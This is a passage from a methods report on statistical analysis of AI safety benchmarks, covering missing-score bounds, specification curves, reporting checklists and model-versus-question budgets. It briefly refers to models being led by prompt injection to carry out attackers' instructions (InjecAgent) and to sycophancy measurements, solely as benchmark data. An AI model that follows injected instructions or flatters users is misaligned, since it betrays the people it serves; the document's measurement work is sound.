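Wang and colleagues tested how much missing scores could change the audit's strongest adjusted result, the correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance across 19 models. Two more models, Cohere's Command R and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, had jailbreak and capability scores but no valid AgentHarm score. The team tried all 10,201 pairs of AgentHarm scores for these two models, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78.

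The missing scores therefore affect the estimate's uncertainty but not its sign. With the 19 models that have complete scores, the developer-level interval is 0.17 to 0.97. If both missing models had a safety score of 0.90, the correlation would be +0.46 and the interval would be −0.22 to 0.90.

That unfavourable case is plausible because failed attempts count as safe, so a model that can barely use tools would score near 1. The audit's records cannot show whether the model or the service that routed requests to it caused Command R's missing result. The +0.72 is best read as a result for models that can complete the AgentHarm procedure.

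These bounds account only for missing scores in the table, not for models that nobody tried to test or errors in the recorded scores.

### Step 7: run every defensible combination

The earlier steps mostly change one choice at a time, but choices can interact. A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Steegen and colleagues proposed it in 2016, and *IPMAN* (2026) quotes their definition, which covers all the data sets that reasonable data processing choices could produce. Leamer's older extreme bounds analysis (1983) seeks only the smallest and largest estimates.

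Specification curve analysis is a close relative. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, set out three steps, which they had first described in a 2015 working paper:

1. List the specifications (combinations of choices) that are justified in theory, statistically valid and not redundant.
2. Run them all and plot the results in order of size, with marks underneath that show which choices produced each one.
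3. Test whether the results as a whole are stronger than chance would produce.

For a capabilities correlation, the third step could mean shuffling the safety scores among the models many times and recalculating the whole curve each time. If few shuffled curves have a median as far from zero as the real curve's, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a simple shuffle treats all models as independent, so it would overstate the certainty of the result when a few developers supply most of the models.

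According to *Specification Curve Analysis*, an entry in FORRT's open-science glossary, a specification curve differs from a multiverse analysis in its plot and formal test.

#### A small specification curve

The audit's InjecAgent figures are enough for a sensitivity analysis. Applying each of the three rules for handling unusable responses to all 18 models, and to the eight sets that each leave out one developer's models, gives 27 correlations between InjecAgent results and developer-reported GPQA scores.

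| Pool | Left out | Counted as safe | Counted as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Without Amazon | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Without Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Without DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Without Google | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Without Meta | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Without Mistral | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| Without OpenAI | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.44 |
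| Without Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The results range from −0.08 to 0.66, with a median of 0.31. All nine results that count unusable responses as attacks are above the 40% line, and the other 18 are below it. Whether a result is above the line therefore depends on how unusable responses are counted, and not on any single developer.

On a plotted curve, the marks for the attack rule would all be at the high end. According to *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), a choice has little influence on the outcome if the marks for each of its options are spread in the same way. In that paper's own curve, the way the analyst modelled time had a strong influence, and few combinations of choices gave an outcome similar to the original study's. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) marks only the three choices that most often overturned each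 published result, which makes them easier to spot.

#### Uses on language models

Nobody appears to have published a full specification curve for a capabilities correlation. The nearest recent example is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested whether a scaffold, the software that organises a model's calls and tools, changes the model's safety scores. It ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses.

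The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. It lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 percentage points. This effect was statistically significant in all 18 specifications of the main curve, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two rules for answers that the software could not read.

Results were less consistent for a second scaffold, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. In a wider exploratory curve of 384 specifications, 74.2% showed a significant improvement in safety, but the main pooled estimate was a decline of 0.8 points, small enough for Gringras to treat as practically no change. The results differ partly because the exploratory curve, which covers five models and varies nine choices, uses a different set of models and choices from the main analysis.

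All 18 specifications pool several models, so even the stable result hides differences between individual models. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) examined choices in how a language model judges other models' answers. The study tested all eight combinations of three changes to the judge's instructions and repeated each setup unchanged. The average score of the model under test ranged from 49.4 to 53.9 out of 100 across the setups.

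The unchanged repeats are the most useful part for anyone planning a specification curve. Rerunning the default setup moved the score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual verdicts. When Yorke placed three identical runs on a leaderboard of 28 models, the tested model came 11th, 7th and 11th. A capabilities correlation uses ranks, so some of the spread between specifications could be noise that would also appear if the same specification were repeated. The agent audit used single runs, so it cannot separate this noise from the effect of changing the specification.

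### How to read the results

A range of estimates across chosen specifications is not a confidence interval, because it isn't guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time. In the AgentHarm example, leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations from −0.28 to 0.37, a range that depends on which developers the analyst removed. The Fisher interval, which accounts for sampling error, is −0.37 to 0.55.

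The gap between the leave-one-out range and the bootstrap interval is often wider in larger pools, because each model has less influence. In the audit's enlarged pool, leaving out any one model kept the correlation between capability and avoidance of harmful acts between −0.25 and −0.12, while the bootstrap interval ran from −0.54 to 0.22. No single model drives the estimate, but the wide bootstrap interval shows that it is still imprecise.

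Gringras's 18 main specifications all draw on the same set of responses, and most differ by one benchmark, one model or a few unreadable answers. Agreement among them rules out those choices as the cause of the effect, but it gives much less support than 18 new experiments would because specifications that share most of their data are not independent.

The share of specifications that reach a threshold also depends on which specifications are included. A third of the 27 InjecAgent results are above the 40% line because one of the three rules produces results that high. If one rule had been left out, the share would have been half or zero, depending on which one. Counting significant results also raises the problem of multiple testing, which Gringras did not correct for across the specifications. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) cites a method that makes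 this correction and supports claims about both the whole set and single specifications.

Resampling a pool of models cannot show how models outside it would behave. For example, neither bootstrapping the models from 2024 and 2025 nor deleting some of them could have predicted the behavior of the models that the audit added later.

### The objection that enough specifications can dissolve any finding

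Thirty-two yes-or-no choices give 4.3 billion combinations, and some of them will probably contradict almost any result. Political scientists are still debating this issue. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran 3.6 billion specifications in a multiverse analysis, which seemed to show that the field's findings are not robust.

*IPMAN* distinguishes two ways of reading such an analysis. One focuses on the estimates and how widely they spread, and the other on which specifications change the result. It reports that scholars tend to prefer the second, but argues that the usual plots do little to support it. The second reading is also better for capabilities correlations. InjecAgent results range from −0.08 to 0.66, but it is more useful to know that the treatment of unusable responses accounts for most of the disagreement about the 40% line.

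The objection holds for lists that include bad choices. A scoring rule that gives wrong labels is not a reasonable alternative, even if someone could have used it. An earlier version of Gringras's paper detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which agreed poorly with the language-model judge specified in the study's plan. Using the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A specification curve that gave both methods equal weight would mostly have measured the faults of the phrase search.

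The rule that counts unusable InjecAgent responses as attacks has a similar weakness. A model whose output makes no sense has not carried out the attacker's instructions, and Wang and colleagues use the rule only as a bound. Without the rule, all 18 remaining specifications are below the 40% line. But this argument comes after the results, when anyone who prefers a low correlation has a reason to make it, so it is less convincing than it would have been beforehand.

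Researchers should therefore fix the list beforehand and register it with a service that records the date. Gringras registered the study and listed 29 open choices before collecting data, though the choices in the final curves do not match that list one to one. The agent audit's written plans offer less protection because their dates can't be verified. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance, which is easier to defend item by item than a list of thousands.

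A fixed list can still be biased, because a team that wants a stable result can register only choices that are unlikely to matter. For capabilities correlations, a credible list should at least include the choices that have changed earlier results: which developers are included, whether the models are base or chat models, which safety metric is used, and how refusals and unusable answers are handled.

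## What a meta-analysis of benchmarks should report

Readers need enough published detail to recalculate a correlation without one developer's models or with another scoring rule. Most proposed reporting rules cover a single benchmark, but a capabilities correlation also depends on which models the researchers tested and how they measured capability.

### Proposals about correlations

Ren and colleagues ask developers to report the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark, but they set no rule for which models to include. They chose varied model families to avoid skewing their own results towards one architecture, without specifying how many families or how wide a range of capability is enough. Two teams could therefore follow the advice for the same benchmark and publish very different correlations.

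In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (also titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*), Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured how much such choices matter. They used published results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks to study benchmark agreement testing, in which researchers compare how a new benchmark and an established one rank models. A capabilities correlation is a special case, with a capability score in place of the established benchmark.

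Their main measure was Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four choices changed the results:

- The established benchmark. Across 20 random models, the instruction-following test Alpaca v2 correlated at 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both are supposed to measure similar abilities.
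- The number of models. With small sets, the correlation had a standard deviation of almost 0.25 from one set to another.
- The range of models. Sets of models with neighbouring ranks gave lower correlations than random sets of the same size, as range restriction predicts.
- The correlation coefficient. Pearson correlations were typically about 0.86 times the Kendall correlation plus 0.21. A Kendall correlation of 0.70 therefore corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.81, so a fixed cutoff of 0.80 could give opposite verdicts on the same data.

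Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several established benchmarks, choosing at least ten models at random from the full range, and judging a correlation against those of comparable benchmarks instead of a fixed cutoff. They also recommend reporting results for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. They tested how much three changes reduced the spread of results:

| Method | Standard deviation of the correlation |
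|---|---|
| Arbitrary choices | 0.31 |
| Averaged reference benchmarks | 0.23 |
| Recommended choice of metric | 0.23 |
| Recommended choice of models | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.10 |

This is good evidence that shared rules make results more consistent, but not that they make them more accurate, because teams that all make the same poor choice will also agree. For example, sampling from the full range of models gives a stable correlation that may not be very informative about frontier models. The results for neighbouring models address this problem.

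Ten models are also too few for most capabilities correlations. With ten, the Fisher interval around 0.40 runs from −0.31 to 0.82.

The relative cutoff is more useful. It counts a benchmark as agreeing with the reference if its correlation is less than one standard deviation below the average for comparable benchmarks. Pairs of capability benchmarks in the 2024 study correlate at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, which would set the cutoff at about 53% instead of 40%. Nine of the study's 22 headline measures, instead of ten, would then count as tracking capability.

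That figure is only a rough substitute, because the rule uses correlations with the capability score itself. Those average about 83%, so the proper line would probably be higher. The rule has the advantage that the line adjusts to the model pool. If all the models are close in capability, capability benchmarks also correlate less with each other, and the line falls.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* makes the broadest recommendation of the three, which is to report each safety score with what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were evaluated. Its appendix lists, for each result, the score, the number of models, the type of uncertainty and the claim the result supports. Other researchers could easily copy this format, although it does not specify which models to choose.

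### Documentation of single benchmarks

Two large reviews show how much benchmark papers usually report. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, screening with GPT-4o mini left 522, and 29 experts made the final selection and coded the articles.

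Of these 445 articles, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The percentages are approximate, because agreement averaged only 0.524 on the 46 articles that were coded twice. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

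Bean and colleagues recommend eight practices, including defining clearly what the benchmark measures, sampling questions representatively and comparing the benchmark with any older dataset it reuses. The most relevant practice here is removing the effect of unrelated skills. If a test requires knowledge that it is not meant to measure, they suggest testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. For a safety benchmark, this adjustment could reduce the measured correlation with capability.

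*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks from machine-learning, language and fairness conferences and a preprint library. The reviewers coded papers in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, which happened after about 160, and then coded 50 more to check. The review describes its counts as indicative trends:

| Practice | Benchmarks | Share |
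|---|---|---|
| Tests only known types of risk | 170 | 81% |
| Uses pass or fail rates as the main or only metric | 166 | 79% |
| Specifies which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 198 | 94% |

For most of the benchmarks in the last row, uncertainty appears only in a disclaimer. The two reviews cover different benchmarks, but together they suggest that researchers mention uncertainty far more often than they calculate it.

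The safety review turns its ten recommendations into a checklist of 37 items, such as confidence intervals, exact model versions and the source of the prompts. It applies the checklist to AIR 2024, a test of harmful requests based on regulations and company policies. AIR 2024 fully meets seven items, partly meets 15 and does not meet the other 15. No item covers how to choose the pool of models or whether to report a capabilities correlation, so a benchmark could meet all 37 without showing whether its scores mostly track capability.

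The review also suggests multiplying a model's failure rate in each category of harm by how common such requests are in real use, which would add another scoring choice. In its example, requests for sexual content are much more common than the other three types. If someone added the four results together, which the review does not do, this category would supply 86% of the weight. Llama 3 8B, which ranks seventh among 20 models on AIR 2024's overall refusal rate, would then rank third. The weighted score may better reflect what users encounter, but its correlation with capabilities could be different.

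According to *Safety, or Just Capability?*, BenchmarkCards (2025) standardises how researchers describe a benchmark's objectives, methods, intended uses and limitations. That would help a meta-analyst decide which benchmarks to group together. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on AI evaluation, has proposed a shared format for evaluation results. This would make it easier to combine scores from different teams, but the scores still wouldn't be comparable if the teams used different prompts or model versions.

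### Why the medical standard is not enough

PRISMA is the usual reporting standard for systematic reviews in medicine. Reviewers who follow it describe how they searched for studies, how many they excluded and why. A meta-analysis of benchmarks can report the same details about its choice of benchmarks.

The statistical methods of medical meta-analysis are harder to apply to benchmarks. Medical trials usually recruit different patients, so their errors are mostly independent and reviewers can average the results. A meta-analysis of benchmarks usually calculates all its correlations from the same models. One model with an unusual capability score can therefore shift all 22 headline correlations in the 2024 study.

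The claim that around half of safety benchmarks track capability rests on 22 measures, of which 45% did. If these were independent random draws from all safety measures, the 95% interval for that share would be about 25% to 66%. But the measures share models, and several come from the same benchmark, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Separate studies may also share models, and treating them as independent would count the same evidence twice.

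### A checklist for capabilities correlations

Published proposals support the first five items on this checklist, at least in part:

1. Models. Give the rule for choosing them, and list each model's version, developer, family and release date. Wang and colleagues ask for the set of models. The other details matter because leaving out one developer's models can change the sign of a correlation.
2. Benchmarks. Describe the search and the reasons for excluding any benchmark, as PRISMA requires for medical studies. The share of safety benchmarks that track capability depends heavily on which ones count.
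3. Scoring rule and direction. Define the metric, state whether higher means safer, and explain how refusals and unusable answers count. The audit by Wang and colleagues supports this item, because R-Judge's correlation with exam knowledge depends heavily on the metric.
4. Prompting. Publish the prompts, settings, access dates and version of any judge, as *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends. Small changes to any of these can change the ranking of models.
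5. Sensitivity ranges. Recalculate the correlation for weaker and stronger models separately, as Perlitz and colleagues suggest. The evidence on agent benchmarks also supports leaving out each developer in turn and trying every reasonable metric.

The other five are inferences from the evidence on how these correlations change:

6. Capability score. List the benchmarks that define it, their weights or loadings, and the share of variance it explains. Two capability scores that correlate at 0.9 can still have quite different correlations with safety.
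7. Missing scores. Give the number of models behind every correlation and the reason for each missing score. If agent tests fail to run on weak models, the remaining pool is more capable than it looks.
8. Clustered intervals. Resample whole developers or model families. The safety review's checklist already includes confidence intervals, but ordinary ones treat eight sizes of one model as eight independent models.
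9. Order of decisions. Separate the choices made before seeing the results from those made afterwards, ideally with a registered plan. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether someone chose a metric because it gave a convenient answer.
10. Score matrix. Release each model's score on each benchmark, with item-level results if possible.

If researchers can provide only one item, the score matrix is the most valuable because it lets readers redo the analysis with a different model pool, capability score or type of interval. For example, readers can calculate the correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA from the agent audit's published scores.

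Detailed scores also help readers find mistakes. The main text of *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* gives Claude 3 Haiku a weighted failure frequency of about 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the appendix swaps these figures. Multiplying the failure rate for sexual content by the frequency of such requests gives (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, which confirms the appendix.

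### How three studies compare

The table applies the checklist to the 2024 study, the 2026 agent audit and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the study of 56 benchmarks.

| Item | Ren and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Desai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly open models from varied families | 22 models from nine developers, later enlarged under written rules | 53 models from 31 families, with a wide range of sizes |
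| Benchmarks | Common tests from several areas of safety | Four agent tests of different behaviours | Two published collections to start from, and four exclusion rules |
| Scoring rule and direction | Higher always means safer | Higher means safer; several metrics for R-Judge | Metrics from the original benchmark papers |
| Prompting | Differs between benchmarks | Fixed questions for capability, official code for safety | No worked examples, temperature of 1 |
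| Sensitivity ranges | Base models and training compute | Developers, metrics, missing scores and added models | Older and newer models, and a second judge |
| Capability score | First principal component of twelve tests | Average of two standardised tests | No single score |
| Missing scores | Compute figures for 21 of 26 chat models | Number of models for each test, with bounds for some gaps | Refusals counted as wrong answers |
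| Clustered intervals | None | By developer, for some results | By model family |
| Order of decisions | No advance plan described | Written notes with dates that outsiders cannot verify | Advance hypotheses for some individual benchmarks |
| Score matrix | Code and capability scores | Logs, scripts and a table of 18 models | Model outputs and scores for each item |

The agent audit does best on the checklist items about missing scores and the order of decisions, partly because the checklist draws on problems that the audit found. Its samples are small, so its estimates are imprecise even where its reporting is good.

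The exclusion rules of Desai and colleagues are a good model for the second item because a reader can see immediately what the results do not cover. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that used non-Latin characters, needed human graders, had unavailable or restricted data, or required more than one turn.

An analyst could also use their data to update the 2024 analysis by building a capability score from the 17 capability benchmarks, correlating it with the safety benchmarks across 53 models, and calculating intervals by model family. This would roughly double the number of models without new model runs. The analyst would still have to decide whether to keep the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues excluded for saturation or formatting problems.

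The 2024 study's main omission is uncertainty intervals. But it was the first to measure how safety benchmarks correlate with capabilities at this scale, and later researchers could find its weaknesses partly because it published so many correlations and each chat model's capability score.

### Whether to pay for more models or more questions

Most items on the checklist take little work to report because researchers already have the information. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* classes confidence intervals as low effort. Running more models is the main expense. With 53 models, 56 benchmarks and up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, Desai and colleagues may have collected almost three million responses. They limited the number of questions and left out multi-turn tasks to reduce computing costs.

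Researchers with a fixed budget can test many models on a few questions each or a few models on many questions. Testing more models reduces the sampling error in the correlation, and using more questions reduces the noise in each score. The table compares four ways to divide 26,000 responses between models and questions, using a hypothetical safety benchmark whose true correlation with capabilities is 0.40. As in the earlier example of a noisy benchmark, the average model passes 70% of the questions, and scores on a 200-question test have a standard deviation of 5 points. The capability score has no error.

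| Models | Questions per model | Expected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2,000 | 0.39 | −0.21 to 0.77 |
| 26 | 1,000 | 0.37 | −0.02 to 0.66 |
| 52 | 500 | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.57 |
| 130 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.45 |

Going from 26 models to 52 is worthwhile because the interval shrinks by almost a third and the expected correlation falls by only 0.02. With 130 models, the interval is narrower still, but noise lowers the expected correlation to 0.30. Researchers could correct for this if they knew the benchmark's reliability.

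The calculation treats the models as independent, so it overstates the gain from adding more sizes of the same model. It also leaves out the resources needed to measure each new model's capability. For a simple question-and-answer benchmark, about 50 models with a few hundred questions each is a reasonable target, provided the models come from as many developers as possible.

Agent benchmarks are harder to run on many models because each task takes many steps and some models cannot complete the procedure at all. Researchers who can test only a few models can still report the correlation with its uncertainty interval and list the models that failed.

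A larger required pool could also favour well-funded groups. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* warns that limited resources could worsen existing inequalities in the research community. Shared data would reduce this problem. If one team publishes capability scores for 50 models, the developers of a new safety benchmark only have to run their own test on those models. Perlitz and colleagues applied this principle in their BenchBench software, which stores results from established benchmarks and recommends which models to test.

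Shared scores become less useful when companies change or withdraw a model. Wang and colleagues note that outsiders cannot fully control which version of a model they use through a company's online service. A shared pool should therefore include many models with downloadable weights, so that later teams can run new benchmarks on the same models.
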